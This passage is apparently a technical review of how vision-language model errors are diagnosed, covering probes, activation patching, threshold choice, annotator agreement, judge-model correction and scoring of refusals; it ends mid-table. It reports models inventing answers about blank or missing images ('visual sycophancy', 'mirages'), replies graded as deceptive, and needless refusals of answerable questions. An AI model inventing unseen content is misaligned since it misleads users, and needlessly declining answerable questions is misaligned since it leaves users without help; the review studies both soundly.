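These estimates could be too high if the probes report evidence that isn't there, or too low if they miss evidence that is. Veikherman and colleagues therefore measure how detection changes when they make the object easier or harder to see. Let $D$ be the share of errors in which the probes find evidence in the original image, $D_+$ the share after highlighting the object, and $D_-$ the share after degrading it. The true share of utilisation failures, $\mu$, then lies between two limits:

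$$1 - \frac{1 - D}{1 - D_-} \;\le\; \mu \;\le\; \frac{D}{D_+}$$

Suppose the probes find evidence in 80% of errors, in 95% after highlighting and in 20% after blurring. The lower limit is 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 75%, and the upper limit is 0.80/0.95 = 84%.

The theorem assumes probe dominance, which has two parts. First, when the evidence is absent, the probes must fail to find it at least as often as they do after blurring, which is 80% of the time in this example. Out of 100 errors, the probes found evidence in 80 and failed to find it in 20. If more than 25 errors had lacked evidence, the probes would have failed to find it in more than 20, so at least 75 errors must have had it. Second, when the evidence is present, the probes must find it at least 95% of the time. Since they found it in 80 errors, at most 84 can have had it.

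The researchers highlighted the object by blurring everything around it and degraded it by adding noise inside the box. The lower limits were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. Highlighting hardly changed detection, so the upper limits are not very informative.

The lower limits depend on the first part of the assumption, which nobody can check directly. Applied to the overall figures, the formula implies that the probes missed the evidence in about 69% of LLaVA's errors after the noise. Their false-alarm rate on errors where the evidence is absent must therefore be no more than 31%. If it were 60%, LLaVA's lower limit would fall from 77.5% to 61%.

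False alarms could be more common than the noise test suggests. The visual tokens of a banana might favour "yellow" because the model has recognised a banana, even if it has lost the colour. Noise also makes the banana harder to recognise, so the test would remove this false signal instead of counting it. But a model that associates bananas with yellow this strongly would usually answer "yellow" too, so the effect should be smaller among wrong answers.

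Some of the errors may also be disagreements about labels. To reduce the number of options, the researchers merged "octagonal" into "triangular", "beige" into "white" and "off white" into "grey". A model that calls an octagonal sign "round" would be marked wrong. If the probe, trained on the same labels, predicts "triangular" for such signs, the answer would count as a utilisation failure.

### A readable answer that may be a habit

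*Encoded but Disconnected* applies the logit lens to the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, rather than to the visual tokens. It tests three models, mainly on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. A wrong answer counts as Prior-Override if it matches the model's habitual answer. Any other wrong answer counts as Encoded-but-Disconnected if the right answer was the top-ranked token in at least one of the middle layers, and as Perception Failure if it was not.

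The table shows the results for 200 wrong answers from each model.

| Model | Habitual answer | Prior-Override | Encoded-but-Disconnected | Perception Failure | Right answer readable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Yes | 52 | 148 | 0 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No | 158 | 18 | 24 | 91.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | No | 84 | 16 | 100 | 68.5 |

On yes/no questions, the Prior-Override label only restates the direction of the answer, as the paper acknowledges. LLaVA's 52 cases are its wrong "yes" answers. Its other 148 errors are wrong "no" answers, which is odd for a model that supposedly tends to answer "yes". The last column is also slightly inconsistent with the others. If InternVL3 had 100 perception failures, the right answer was readable in at most 50% of its errors, but the column lists 68.5%. The paper notes that the counts depend on which layers are included, which may explain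 the difference.

The readable answers could come from a bias towards "yes" in the middle layers, regardless of the picture. According to the paper, "yes" was the top-ranked token in those layers for 95 to 100% of the wrong "no" answers, but "no" was top-ranked for less than 5% of the wrong "yes" answers. Such a bias would produce the same pattern. For LLaVA, it would make the right answer appear readable in 148 of 200 errors, or 74%, almost exactly the reported figure. Applying the logit lens to grey images, and to questions the model correctly answers "no", would test this explanation.

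### Activation patching and why it found almost nothing

An answer that can be read from the model's hidden states may have no influence on what the model writes. Activation patching tests for influence by copying part of one run into another. The researcher runs the model on one example, the donor, and saves the hidden state at one layer and position. The researcher then runs the model on a second example, the receiver, replaces the hidden state at the same layer and position with the saved one, and lets the model finish. If the receiver's answer changes to match the donor's, the copied state helps determine the answer.

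*Encoded but Disconnected* patched activations from runs with right answers into runs with wrong ones. Patching whole layers corrected none of 50 answers in LLaVA, none of 44 in Qwen and at most one of 50 in InternVL3. Patching single attention heads in Qwen also corrected none. The paper reports 12,600 of these single-head attempts, but the factors it lists multiply to 100,800. It concludes that the answer readable inside the model does not cause the final one.

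The choice of donors undermines this conclusion. Each donor had to have a different correct answer from its receiver. Suppose the receiver is a picture of a chair, and the model wrongly said "no" when asked whether it showed a chair. The donor's correct answer must then be "no", and the model gave that answer. Even if the copied state completely controlled the output, the receiver's answer would still be "no". On yes/no questions, the experiment would therefore show no effect whether or not the copied state matters.

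A better version would take states from donors with the opposite answer and copy them into questions that the model answers correctly. If the model then switched to the donor's answer, that would show that the copied state influences the output.

One attention head in InternVL3 was an exception, and patching it corrected 13 of 50 answers. On a second sample, patching it corrected 16 of 50, while inserting random noise of the same size corrected seven and patching another head in the same layer corrected none. A donor could only have supplied the wrong answer, so these corrections look more like the result of disturbing the head than of transferring information.

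The paper also tests two repairs on errors it has already sorted using the correct answers. One adds the middle layers' scores to the final scores. It corrected 122 of LLaVA's 142 Encoded-but-Disconnected errors and none of the 51 Prior-Override errors. The other instructs Qwen and InternVL3 to answer "yes" when uncertain. It corrected about a fifth of their Prior-Override errors and almost none of their other errors.

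We would expect both results if the repairs simply pushed the models towards "yes". In all three models, the errors that responded to the repairs were wrong "no" answers, and those that didn't were wrong "yes" answers. Such a push would also make some correct "no" answers wrong, and the paper reports that neither repair raised accuracy when applied to the whole benchmark. The repairs are therefore weak evidence that the three categories are different mechanisms.

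### What "encoded" can mean

In its weakest sense, "encoded" means that a probe can read the answer. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, show how misleading this can be. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another. A probe could tell "above" from "below" with 94% accuracy, while the model's answers were 59% correct. Strengthening the signal the probe had found raised the model's accuracy to 79%. This looked like clear evidence that the model had knowledge it did not use.

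They then replaced the pictures with grey ones. The model's accuracy was 60%, about the same as with the real pictures, and strengthening the signal still raised it by 19 points. The model tended to say "above" whatever the picture showed, and both the probe and the repair had picked up this tendency. By contrast, accuracy on left and right fell from 82% to 49% without the picture. For front and back, accuracy was 31% with the picture and 45% without it, so the model was using a real visual cue the wrong way round.

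Even information that does come from the image may have no effect on the answer. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, asked models which of four shapes in one picture was a copy of a marked shape in another. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 41% of the time, while a probe on the hidden state from which it answers was right 64% of the time. Removing the part of the hidden state that the probe relied on, or making it two or four times as strong, changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Compared with the patching experiment, this is better evidence that a model can contain an answer that a probe can read but the model doesn't use.

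The table compares the evidence for VELens with the evidence for the yes/no readings in *Encoded but Disconnected*.

| Claim | VELens | Yes/no readings |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer is readable | In 84.4% and 70.0% of errors | In 68.5 to 91.0% of errors |
| The reading comes from the image | Supported: heavy noise on the object cut LLaVA's detection rate from 86.5% to 10.4% | No test with the image removed |
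| The reading influences the answer | Not tested | Tested with donors that could not show an influence |
| The model could use the information | Some support from an attention test | Weak, because the repairs push towards "yes" |

In the attention test, Veikherman and colleagues increased the model's attention to the object at every layer, giving the object's visual tokens about seven times as much weight before the weights were rescaled. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which VELens had found evidence and 12% of the others. VELens therefore identifies errors that are easier to correct, as we would expect if the model could use the evidence. The change also made about 5% of the correct answers wrong.

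The result has two weaknesses. Errors with detectable evidence may involve larger or clearer objects, and such errors could be easier to correct by any method. About three quarters of these errors also remained, so directing attention to the right place was often not enough. Drawing attention to a different region of the same size would show how much of the effect depends on the object. The test also requires someone to mark the object in advance. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, 2026) describes a method that instead uses the model's deep-layer attention to find and highlight the relevant regions, and reports consistent gains in four model families.

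Even when the information is present and relevant, the model may need training to use it. In a second task, Zhang asked models to match a part of one object to the same part of another object of the same kind. The visual tokens contained information about the match, but little of it reached the place where the model forms its answer. Training 32 attention heads that compare the two pictures, about 0.02% of Qwen3-VL-8B's parameters, raised accuracy from 43.0% to 71.2%. Training the same number of random heads in the same layers raised it to 67.7%, so most of the gain did not depend on choosing those particular heads.

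Zhang's work also shows that the size of the gap depends on what information the probe receives. *VLMs Need Words* argues that the gap between what models encode and what they answer is much larger for things without names. But its probe was given the exact locations of the shapes, while the model had to find them. When Zhang used a probe without this advantage, the gaps for squiggles and for nameable shapes differed by less than 3 points. VELens similarly receives the box around the object, so some of the failures it labels as utilisation failures may be failures to find the right object.

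### Recognising the object and knowing the fact

For many questions, the picture supplies only part of the answer. To say where a pictured moth is native, a model has to recognise the species and then recall a fact about it. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, separate these steps by asking four open models follow-up questions. They used questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings and wildlife, and excluded any that one of the models could answer when shown a white image instead of the picture.

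The first step tests recognition by asking the model whether the picture shows the correct entity, then asking the same about three random alternatives of the same type. To pass, the model must say "yes" to the correct entity and "no" to all three alternatives, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time. If the model passes but gets the original question wrong, the next step is to ask that question again with the entity's name in it.

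| Outcome | What the model does | Wildlife questions (%) | Other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | Fails the recognition test | 6.4–26.4 | 9.2–22.7 |
| Unrecallable fact | Passes, and answers correctly only when given the name | 13.0–21.3 | 14.4–21.0 |
| Unknown fact | Passes, but is wrong even when given the name | 50.7–63.8 | 36.8–37.7 |

In one example, a model placed Mukden Palace in Beijing and, when asked, said the picture showed the Forbidden City. In another, a model correctly confirmed that a moth was a pale tussock but said it came from North America instead of Europe and Asia. An encoder that captured more detail might help with the palace but probably not with the moth.

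"Unrecallable fact" is the least certain category, because a model might reject three random mammals without knowing which species it is looking at. Giving it the name would then supply missing visual information as well as help it recall the fact. Still, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues report a similar difference in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025). In their tests, models recalled facts about half as well when they saw an entity as when they read its name.

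In a fourth outcome besides success, the picture is too poor for recognition. The researchers created these cases by degrading pictures until the model stopped recognising the entity. Their probes distinguished these cases well from unknown entities, but this result may not carry over to naturally poor photographs. It was much harder to tell, before the model answered, whether it did not know a fact or knew it but could not recall it. The best probe had an average precision–recall score of 53.5, compared with 49.8 for random guessing.

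The predicted outcome then determined which repair GPT-5 carried out: restoring the picture, identifying the entity, putting the entity's name into the question, or supplying relevant facts. Accuracy rose by 30.8 to 39.3 points. In most cases, the largest share of the gain came from supplying facts, so much of the improvement reflects GPT-5's knowledge. Supplying facts for every question, regardless of the predicted outcome, would show how much the diagnosis adds.

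### Invented pictures and guesses from the text

The same distinction between reading and using information matters when a model answers without an image. *Mirage Probes* proposes that such answers, which Asadi and colleagues call mirages, have two causes. One is textual bias, where the model infers the answer from the question alone. The other is a spurious image, where the model forms an internal representation of visual content that isn't there and answers from that.

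The researchers looked for signs of mirages in answers that models gave with the image present. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and not mirage-like if its response without the image was that one was needed. To keep the probes from relying on the topic, they compared paraphrases of the same question that produced different labels.

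On the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD, simple probes on these paraphrases identified the label with about 75% accuracy in Ovis2.5-2B and 72% in Qwen3-VL-32B. Probes that used the difference between the activations with and without the image reached 97% and 96%. However, the label itself depends on the answer without the image, so these probes may reach higher accuracy simply by detecting that one of the two replies was a refusal.

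The evidence for two causes comes from comparing benchmarks. The probes usually worked better on VQA-RAD than on MMMU-Pro or MedXpertQA, two benchmarks of expert questions. The researchers suggest that mirages on VQA-RAD come mostly from spurious images, while the other benchmarks mix both causes. To support this, they measure how much the question's text helps the model find the right answer, using the Prior Harnessing Index (PHI):

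$$\text{PHI} = \log p(\text{right answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{right answer} \mid \text{“What is the answer?”})$$

If the full question raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.6, PHI is ln 3, about 1.1. For Ovis, PHI averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where the text made the right answer less probable. GPT-5 mini classified 98% of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like answers as needing the image, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA.

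These results suggest that text alone does not explain the VQA-RAD mirages, but they don't show that the model formed a false picture. It could have guessed a common diagnosis without representing any visual detail. The abstract presents the two causes as established, while the conclusion calls them a hypothesis.

If a false picture exists, it is unlikely to be in the visual tokens. These tokens come before the question, so they can't contain an invention the question prompted, and the researchers found no trace of mirages in the encoder or the connector. The false picture would have to form at the later text positions. To show this, researchers would need to read an invented detail there before the model writes it, then change the detail and check whether the answer changes with it.

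## Setting thresholds and checking the labels

A probe's confidence, a LAD score and a VNS score all vary continuously, so someone has to choose the value at which a case changes category. Hong and Quan chose 1.5 for LAD and 1.0 for VNS. The third test has no threshold, but it relies on a judge model, which can misread the replies.

### Where 1.5 and 1.0 come from

Hong and Quan explain the LAD threshold by saying that at that value each token of a refusal anchor becomes about 4.5 times as probable, but this only restates the number. They also say it is where perceptual blindness "first becomes meaningfully populated", which amounts to choosing it for convenience.

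The VNS threshold is 1.0, a round number near the 25th percentile of all scores, which the paper gives as 0.95. That percentile seems to come from the seven models in the paper's early version. Across all nine models, 1,888 of the 9,000 pairs score 1.0 or less, which puts the threshold at about the 21st percentile. Choosing a threshold by percentile largely decides in advance how many pairs will fall below it, however well the models use their images.

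If either threshold marked a natural boundary, few pairs would have scores near it, and moving it slightly would change little. Hong and Quan varied one threshold at a time and kept the other at its usual value. These are the shares (%) for all nine models together:

| Threshold | Perceptual blindness | Language shortcut | Visual sycophancy | Robust refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD 0.5 | 0.1 | 21.0 | 31.1 | 47.8 |
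| LAD 1.0 | 0.8 | 20.7 | 30.8 | 47.8 |
| LAD 1.5, VNS 1.0 (published) | 5.6 | 18.6 | 28.1 | 47.8 |
| LAD 2.0 | 12.5 | 15.7 | 24.2 | 47.6 |
| LAD 2.5 | 20.7 | 12.6 | 20.7 | 46.0 |
| VNS 0.5 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 35.8 | 51.6 |
| VNS 0.75 | 5.6 | 12.2 | 32.0 | 50.3 |
| VNS 1.5 | 5.6 | 32.5 | 21.0 | 40.9 |
| VNS 2.0 | 5.6 | 47.7 | 14.7 | 32.0 |

There is no sign of a gap in the scores near either threshold. Each 0.25 increase in the VNS threshold moves another 5 to 8% of all pairs into the language shortcut category, and the increases just below and just above 1.0 move about the same share. The perceptual blindness category also keeps growing on both sides of 1.5.

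### Which conclusions survive

Moving the VNS threshold from 0.5 to 2.0 raises language shortcuts from 7.0% to 47.7% and lowers visual sycophancy from 35.8% to 14.7%. Visual sycophancy is the most common failure at 1.0, but language shortcuts overtake it by 1.5 and outnumber even robust refusals at 2.0.

The blind shortcut rate doesn't depend on either threshold, and it caps the visual sycophancy rate because that category requires an invented answer. At any threshold, the visual sycophancy rate can't exceed 1.1% for Qwen3-VL-32B or 14.2% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. The large differences between these models and Pixtral-12B are therefore real differences in behaviour, at least on black images.

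Pixtral-12B's rank as the most sycophantic model is less secure. If Hong and Quan dropped only the LAD test, Pixtral-12B would still rank first, with at least 72% against at most 60% for Molmo2-4B. If they also dropped the VNS test, every invented answer would count as visual sycophancy, and Molmo2-4B would lead with 99.4%.

The rise in visual sycophancy with size in Qwen2.5-VL also depends on the threshold. As the VNS threshold falls towards zero, each model's visual sycophancy share approaches its blind shortcut rate, which is lower for the 72B model than for the 7B model. At some threshold below 1.0, the 72B model therefore becomes less sycophantic than the 7B model. In Llama-3.2, sycophancy still rises with size at a lower threshold, because the blind shortcut rate also rises with size, from 45.8% to 76.4%.

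The published sweeps only give results for the nine models combined. A developer who cares about one model should repeat the sweeps with that model's scores, which doesn't require running the model again.

### Moving the thresholds to another dataset

A model's scores can be higher or lower on a new dataset, so the same threshold may cut off a different share of cases. Hong and Quan tested this on 200 yes/no questions from HallusionBench, which includes many charts and tables. They also tried percentile anchoring, which replaces each threshold with the score at the same percentile in the new dataset.

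For Pixtral-12B, 5.3% of the original LAD scores were at or below 1.5, and 15.1% of the VNS scores were at or below 1.0. On HallusionBench, the scores at those percentiles were 1.33 and 0.78, which became the new thresholds. The table shows the percentage of pairs that passed both tests.

| Model | Original dataset | HallusionBench, same thresholds | HallusionBench, re-anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
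| Pixtral-12B | 79.9 | 66.5 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.4 | 73.5 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.6 | 99.0 | 96.0 |

The method partly guarantees the return to 79.0%, which Hong and Quan present as evidence that the shares are stable once the thresholds are re-anchored. The thresholds are set so that about 5.3% of the pairs fail the first test and about 15.1% have a VNS below the second threshold. Depending on how much these two groups overlap, roughly 80% to 85% of the pairs must pass both tests, apart from rounding, so almost any set of scores would have produced a similar match.

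Re-anchoring can also hide a real change. Pixtral-12B may be worse at detecting a missing image when the question is about a chart. If so, the drop to 66.5% is real, and re-anchoring hides it. The scores alone can't show whether this happened, but people could read a sample of replies from both datasets and check whether the same score goes with the same behaviour. Hong and Quan sensibly recommend reporting results with both sets of thresholds. They had no judge labels for HallusionBench, so the comparison doesn't cover the split between invented answers and refusals.

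### What two annotators found

The two annotators whose codes Hong and Quan compared with VNS answered two more questions about each of the 150 pairs. They worked independently, and neither had a computer science background. They saw both images, the question and both replies, but no labels or model names. Hong and Quan had drawn 50 pairs from each of three categories: perceptual blindness, language shortcut and the old version of visual sycophancy. The correction later split the 50 pairs in the last category into 26 cases of visual sycophancy and 24 robust refusals.

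| Question about the reply to the black image | Raw agreement (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does it say or hint that something is wrong with the image? | 97.3 | 0.94 |
| Is its final answer the same as with the photograph, different or missing? | 90.0 | 0.84 |
| Is it a direct answer, a hedged answer or a non-answer? | 91.3 | 0.75 |

Cohen's kappa adjusts the raw agreement for agreement by chance:

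$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator had assigned codes at random, using each code as often as they actually did. The third question has higher raw agreement than the second but a lower kappa. Most replies to it were direct answers, so random coding would have produced about 65% agreement, compared with about 38% for the second question.

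Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, suggest interpreting kappa in terms of disagreement. A kappa of 0.75 means that the annotators disagreed a quarter as often as chance would predict. They also recommend confidence intervals, which Hong and Quan do not give. With 150 pairs, the approximate 95% interval for the third question is 0.62 to 0.88. These values show that the questions were clear enough for two people to give similar answers, but not that the four categories are correct.

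LAD separated replies that mentioned or hinted at a problem from those that did not with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.885. This means that if one reply was picked at random from each group, the reply that mentioned or hinted at a problem had the higher LAD score 88.5% of the time. The AUC for VNS was 0.749.

An AUC does not depend on any particular threshold, as *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* notes, so it can't justify one. Replies with no sign of a problem averaged a LAD of 2.06, well above 1.5, and the others averaged 4.10. The AUC for LAD may also partly reflect differences between models. A third of the sample came from perceptual blindness, and most pairs in that category come from Molmo2-4B, which has low LAD scores and nearly always invents an answer. A separate AUC for each model would show how much these differences affect the result.

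The table gives the annotators' codes by category, as percentages of the replies on which they agreed.

| Category | Says or hints at a problem | Answer changed or missing | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | 0.0 | 65.2 | 91.7 |
| Language shortcut | 34.0 | 48.8 | 74.4 |
| Visual sycophancy | 19.2 | 79.2 | 96.0 |
| Robust refusal | 95.7 | 77.3 | 66.7 |

Two thirds of the robust refusals counted as direct answers because the instructions treated "no, there is no car" as a direct answer, even if the reply added that the image was black. The third question is therefore a poor check on the judge's distinction between invented answers and refusals. Hong and Quan report that, of the 97 replies the judge had marked as inventing content, the annotators coded 91 (94%) as direct answers. They give no equivalent figure for replies marked as refusals, but the table suggests only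 about a third would match.

### What 25 cases can support

Of the 25 visual-sycophancy replies in the final comparison, 20 (80%) gave a direct answer without indicating that the image was blank. The earlier version of the paper reported 44% for the same 20 replies because its category also included explicit refusals, which brought the total to 45.

A suitable 95% interval for 20 out of 25 (the Wilson interval) runs from 61% to 91%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the usual method, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, on small samples. If all 25 replies had shown no sign, that method would have given an interval of zero width at 100%, while the Wilson interval would have run from 87% to 100%.

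The sample therefore supports the claim that most such replies give the reader no warning. It is too small to distinguish 80% from 70%, or to compare nine models that average fewer than three replies each. The percentage is also high partly because the judge had already kept most replies that mention a black image out of the category.

### Whether all three tests are needed

Hong and Quan removed one test at a time to see which distinctions would disappear. Without the LAD test, the 500 perceptually blind pairs split into 279 cases of visual sycophancy, 216 language shortcuts and 5 robust refusals. Without the VNS test, language shortcuts spread over the last two categories. Without the third test, invented answers and refusals merge into one category that contains 75.9% of all pairs.

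This confirms that no test is redundant, since LAD and VNS also share only 13% of their variance. But removing a rule from almost any sorting scheme would move some cases, so the result doesn't show that the groups differ in a way that matters. Merging invented answers with refusals clearly loses something important. The case for LAD is weaker, because models invented an answer in 98.8% of the perceptually blind pairs and, by definition, in all cases of visual sycophancy.

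Better evidence would be a difference in something the rules don't use, such as accuracy with the original photograph. Accuracy was 66.6% for perceptual blindness, 69.4% for language shortcut, 69.9% for visual sycophancy and 73.4% for robust refusal. Most of the gap between the last two comes from their different mixes of models. If each model had the same accuracy in every category, the mixes alone would give about 70.0% for visual sycophancy and 72.7% for robust refusal.

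The scores also barely separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.55 for LAD and 0.56 for VNS. Hong and Quan conclude that the scores measure the mechanism rather than correctness. They may be right, since a model can answer correctly from general knowledge, but a score that measured nothing would also have an AUC near 0.5.

Across the nine models, the more accurate ones tended to show less visual sycophancy (a rank correlation of −0.65). Without the two Qwen3-VL models, the correlation weakens to −0.25.

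### Error labels from a judge that sees only text

Judge models are the usual way to label thousands of answers. Erol used GPT-4o to sort the errors of two small VLMs: a 4-bit Qwen2.5-VL-7B and SmolVLM2-500M, which has about one fifteenth as many parameters. The judge received the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but not the image. It labelled 100 failures per model from VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, and 100 from COCO Captions. Converting the published percentages back into counts gives this table:

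| Label | VQAv2: SmolVLM2 | VQAv2: Qwen | Captions: SmolVLM2 | Captions: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object blindness | 19 | 15 | 41 | 16 |
| Semantic drift | 50 | 28 | 47 | 77 |
| Prior bias | 3 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Spatial error | 19 | 24 | 8 | 3 |
| Other | 9 | 22 | 4 | 4 |

Semantic drift (right object, wrong detail) is the most common label in all four columns. Erol suggests that Qwen's stronger language model leads to more prior bias, at 20.4% compared with 4.2% for the other model. Those percentages exclude the last two rows and represent only 11 and 3 answers. Erol acknowledges that the two models also differ in size, architecture and numerical precision.

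A judge without the image can't tell whether a missing object was prominent, whether an extra detail was real, or whether the reference answer was wrong. In one example, the reference caption was "Two women waiting at a bench next to a street." Qwen described two people at a bus stop with modern buildings and palm trees. The judge can't tell from the text whether the palm trees were in the photograph or invented. This may be why it found no prior bias in captions, since an invented but plausible detail looks like a true one that the reference omits.

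The labelling method can also determine the result. Erol first tried a simple keyword rule, which labelled every caption failure as object blindness. It gave the same label to two replies to "Are the boats seaworthy?" because neither contained the reference answer, "yes", although both mentioned the boats. Erol relabels them as semantic drift, but Qwen's reply, that the image was not enough to tell, is arguably the best answer.

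Erol does not measure how often a second judge or a person would assign the same label. The paper reports values from the kappa formula (0.017 and −0.038), but these compare the two models' failures on different images. Erol states that they do not measure agreement between raters.

Hong and Quan's judge has an easier task. It is told that the picture is black, so it can recognise most invented content from the text alone.

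### Judges that can see the image

Even when a judge model is given the image, it can catch most errors of one type and miss nearly all of another. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's labels with human labels for 120 descriptions of scientific charts. GPT-4o, which had the chart and an expert description, caught wrong numbers in 47 of the 55 descriptions where people had found them, but caught invented content in only 2 of 30.

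In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) asked six VLMs to choose the better of two answers about an image. Adding the image improved accuracy by less than 3 points on one benchmark and less than 5 on another. The models preferred the more informative answer even when it was wrong. On the first benchmark, GPT-4o was 59 points less accurate when the more informative answer was the worse one. A VLM judge with this bias could choose an invented answer over an honest refusal.

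The reference answer may also be wrong or ambiguous. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), three authors checked 127 apparent VLM errors and concluded by majority vote that 20 (15.7%) came from a bad or ambiguous annotation. As judges, GPT-5.4 gave that label to 2.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 to 10.5%. These rates may not be comparable, because the human sample deliberately included more suspect questions, and the judges' percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 127. Claude agreed with the majority on 84.3% of the questions, the same score a judge would get by calling every case a genuine model error.

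### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Hong and Quan inspected 200 random samples and found their judge about 95% accurate. The effect of the remaining errors depends on how often the model invents answers. Suppose a judge correctly labels 95% of invented answers and 95% of refusals. If a model invents answers to 1% of questions, the measured rate would be 5.9%, and most of the flagged replies would be false alarms. If it invents answers to 90%, the measured rate would be 86%.

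Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here $\theta$ is the corrected rate, $p$ is the share of replies that the judge flags, $q_1$ is the share of invented answers it correctly flags, and $q_0$ is the share of other replies it correctly leaves unflagged. In the second example, $\theta$ is (0.86 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.90 = 0.90. People have to label a sample of replies to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$, and the confidence interval should reflect the uncertainty in both.

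The judge's error rates may differ between models. Hong and Quan's judge flagged only 1.1% of Qwen3-VL-32B's replies, so it can't have wrongly flagged 5% of that model's refusals. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one shared correction to compare models when the judge's quality differs between them. The check on 200 samples covered only about 22 replies per model, which is too few to estimate these differences.

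### What to report with a diagnosis

- The replacement image, the exact anchors and the numerical precision of the model.
- Both thresholds, the reason for choosing them, and each model's category shares at several other values.
- The blind shortcut rate, which needs no threshold.
- For a new dataset, the results with the original thresholds and with re-anchored ones.
- The number of replies that people read in each category, with kappa and confidence intervals.
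- The judge's name and prompt, whether it saw the image, and its error rates in both directions for each model.
- The share of reference answers that people consider wrong or ambiguous.

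## What the model should do instead, and attempts to get it there

Hong and Quan call robust refusal the ideal response to a blank image, and Asadi and colleagues expect a model that receives no picture to decline and ask for it. Declining makes sense when there is nothing to see, but it is the wrong response to a clear photograph that shows something odd. A developer who trains a model to decline more often therefore also has to decide when it should still answer.

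### Robust behaviour, case by case

| Situation | Example | Robust reply | Is declining right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image missing | "What does this X-ray show?" with no file attached | Reports that no image arrived and asks for it | Yes |
| Image blank or corrupted | A black frame, or a photograph with its lower half lost | Reports the damage and answers only from the intact part | Yes, for whatever the damage hides |
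| Image unrelated to the question | A question about a child, with a picture of an empty car park | States what the picture shows and asks whether it is the right one | Usually, although "no child is visible" can be a complete answer |
| Image contradicts a false premise | "What colour is the bus?" with a picture of a red train | Points out that it is a train, then gives its colour | No |
| Image contradicts expectation | "How many legs?" with a pig edited to have five | Answers "five" | No |
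| User contradicts the model's reading | "There is only one kidney" when the scan shows two | Checks the image again and changes the answer only if the image supports the user | No |
| Image not needed | "What does Fidelity specialize in?" | Answers from general knowledge, and mentions a missing picture if there is one | No |

Even in the first three cases, a bare refusal leaves out useful information. A user who reads "I cannot determine the answer" may conclude that the photograph was unclear, when in fact the upload failed and sending it again would solve the problem.

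A model can get worse at asking for missing information even as its overall score improves. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-5.2 on one set of text-only health conversations (96.6% against 94.5%) but was worse at seeking context when information might be missing.

The last row of the table conflicts with the blind shortcut rate, which counts an answer from general knowledge as invented if the image was black. A model that followed the table perfectly could therefore have a rate above zero.

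### Counting needless refusals

A model that declines every question passes any test made up only of unanswerable ones. The test therefore also needs answerable questions, and the score has to count refusals of those as errors. This invented example has 100 questions with a usable picture and 100 without one:

| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Declines when there is no usable picture | 95 | 80 |
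| Declines when there is a usable picture | 40 | 5 |
| Answers correctly when there is a usable picture | 51 | 76 |

Model A does better on the first row, but failed uploads are presumably much rarer in use than in this test. If 10 uploads in 1,000 fail, model A catches one or two more of them than model B, but it needlessly declines about 396 questions, compared with about 50 for model B.

Several published scores don't count needless refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports recall on AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues designed to test whether language models decline underspecified, ill-posed or unanswerable questions. GPT-5 Thinking had a recall of 0.53 and its predecessor o3 had 0.44, so both answered roughly half of the questions they should have declined. A model that declined every question would have a recall of 1.0.

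The visual test by Miah and colleagues includes some cases with the right picture, but a model that declined every case would still have a headline mirage rate of zero. *FPCO-Dialog* handles this better because it also counts how often models wrongly correct a user's true descriptions.

The simplest remedy is to report right, wrong and declined answers separately. OpenAI reports the first two rates for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without pictures. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, while GPT-5 Thinking Mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly. If the models declined the rest, refusals rose from about 1% to 52%. Per 100 questions, the newer model gave two fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones, which almost any user would prefer.

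Anthropic (2026) also marks answers as right, wrong or declined, then weighs the right ones against the wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than Sonnet 5 and slightly more wrong ones, and scored higher overall. If each wrong answer cancels one right answer, a model that declines every question scores zero.

### How laboratories test for missing inputs

OpenAI's test uses CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers, with all the images removed. The score is the share of replies that a grader classifies as deceptive, which OpenAI defines as misrepresenting the model's reasoning or actions. A model can invent a chart reading without doing either, so calling the reply deceptive assumes more than the test shows, much as with "sycophancy" in Hong and Quan's scheme.

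The table shows the percentages of replies classified as deceptive. The figures come from the GPT-5 card and from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
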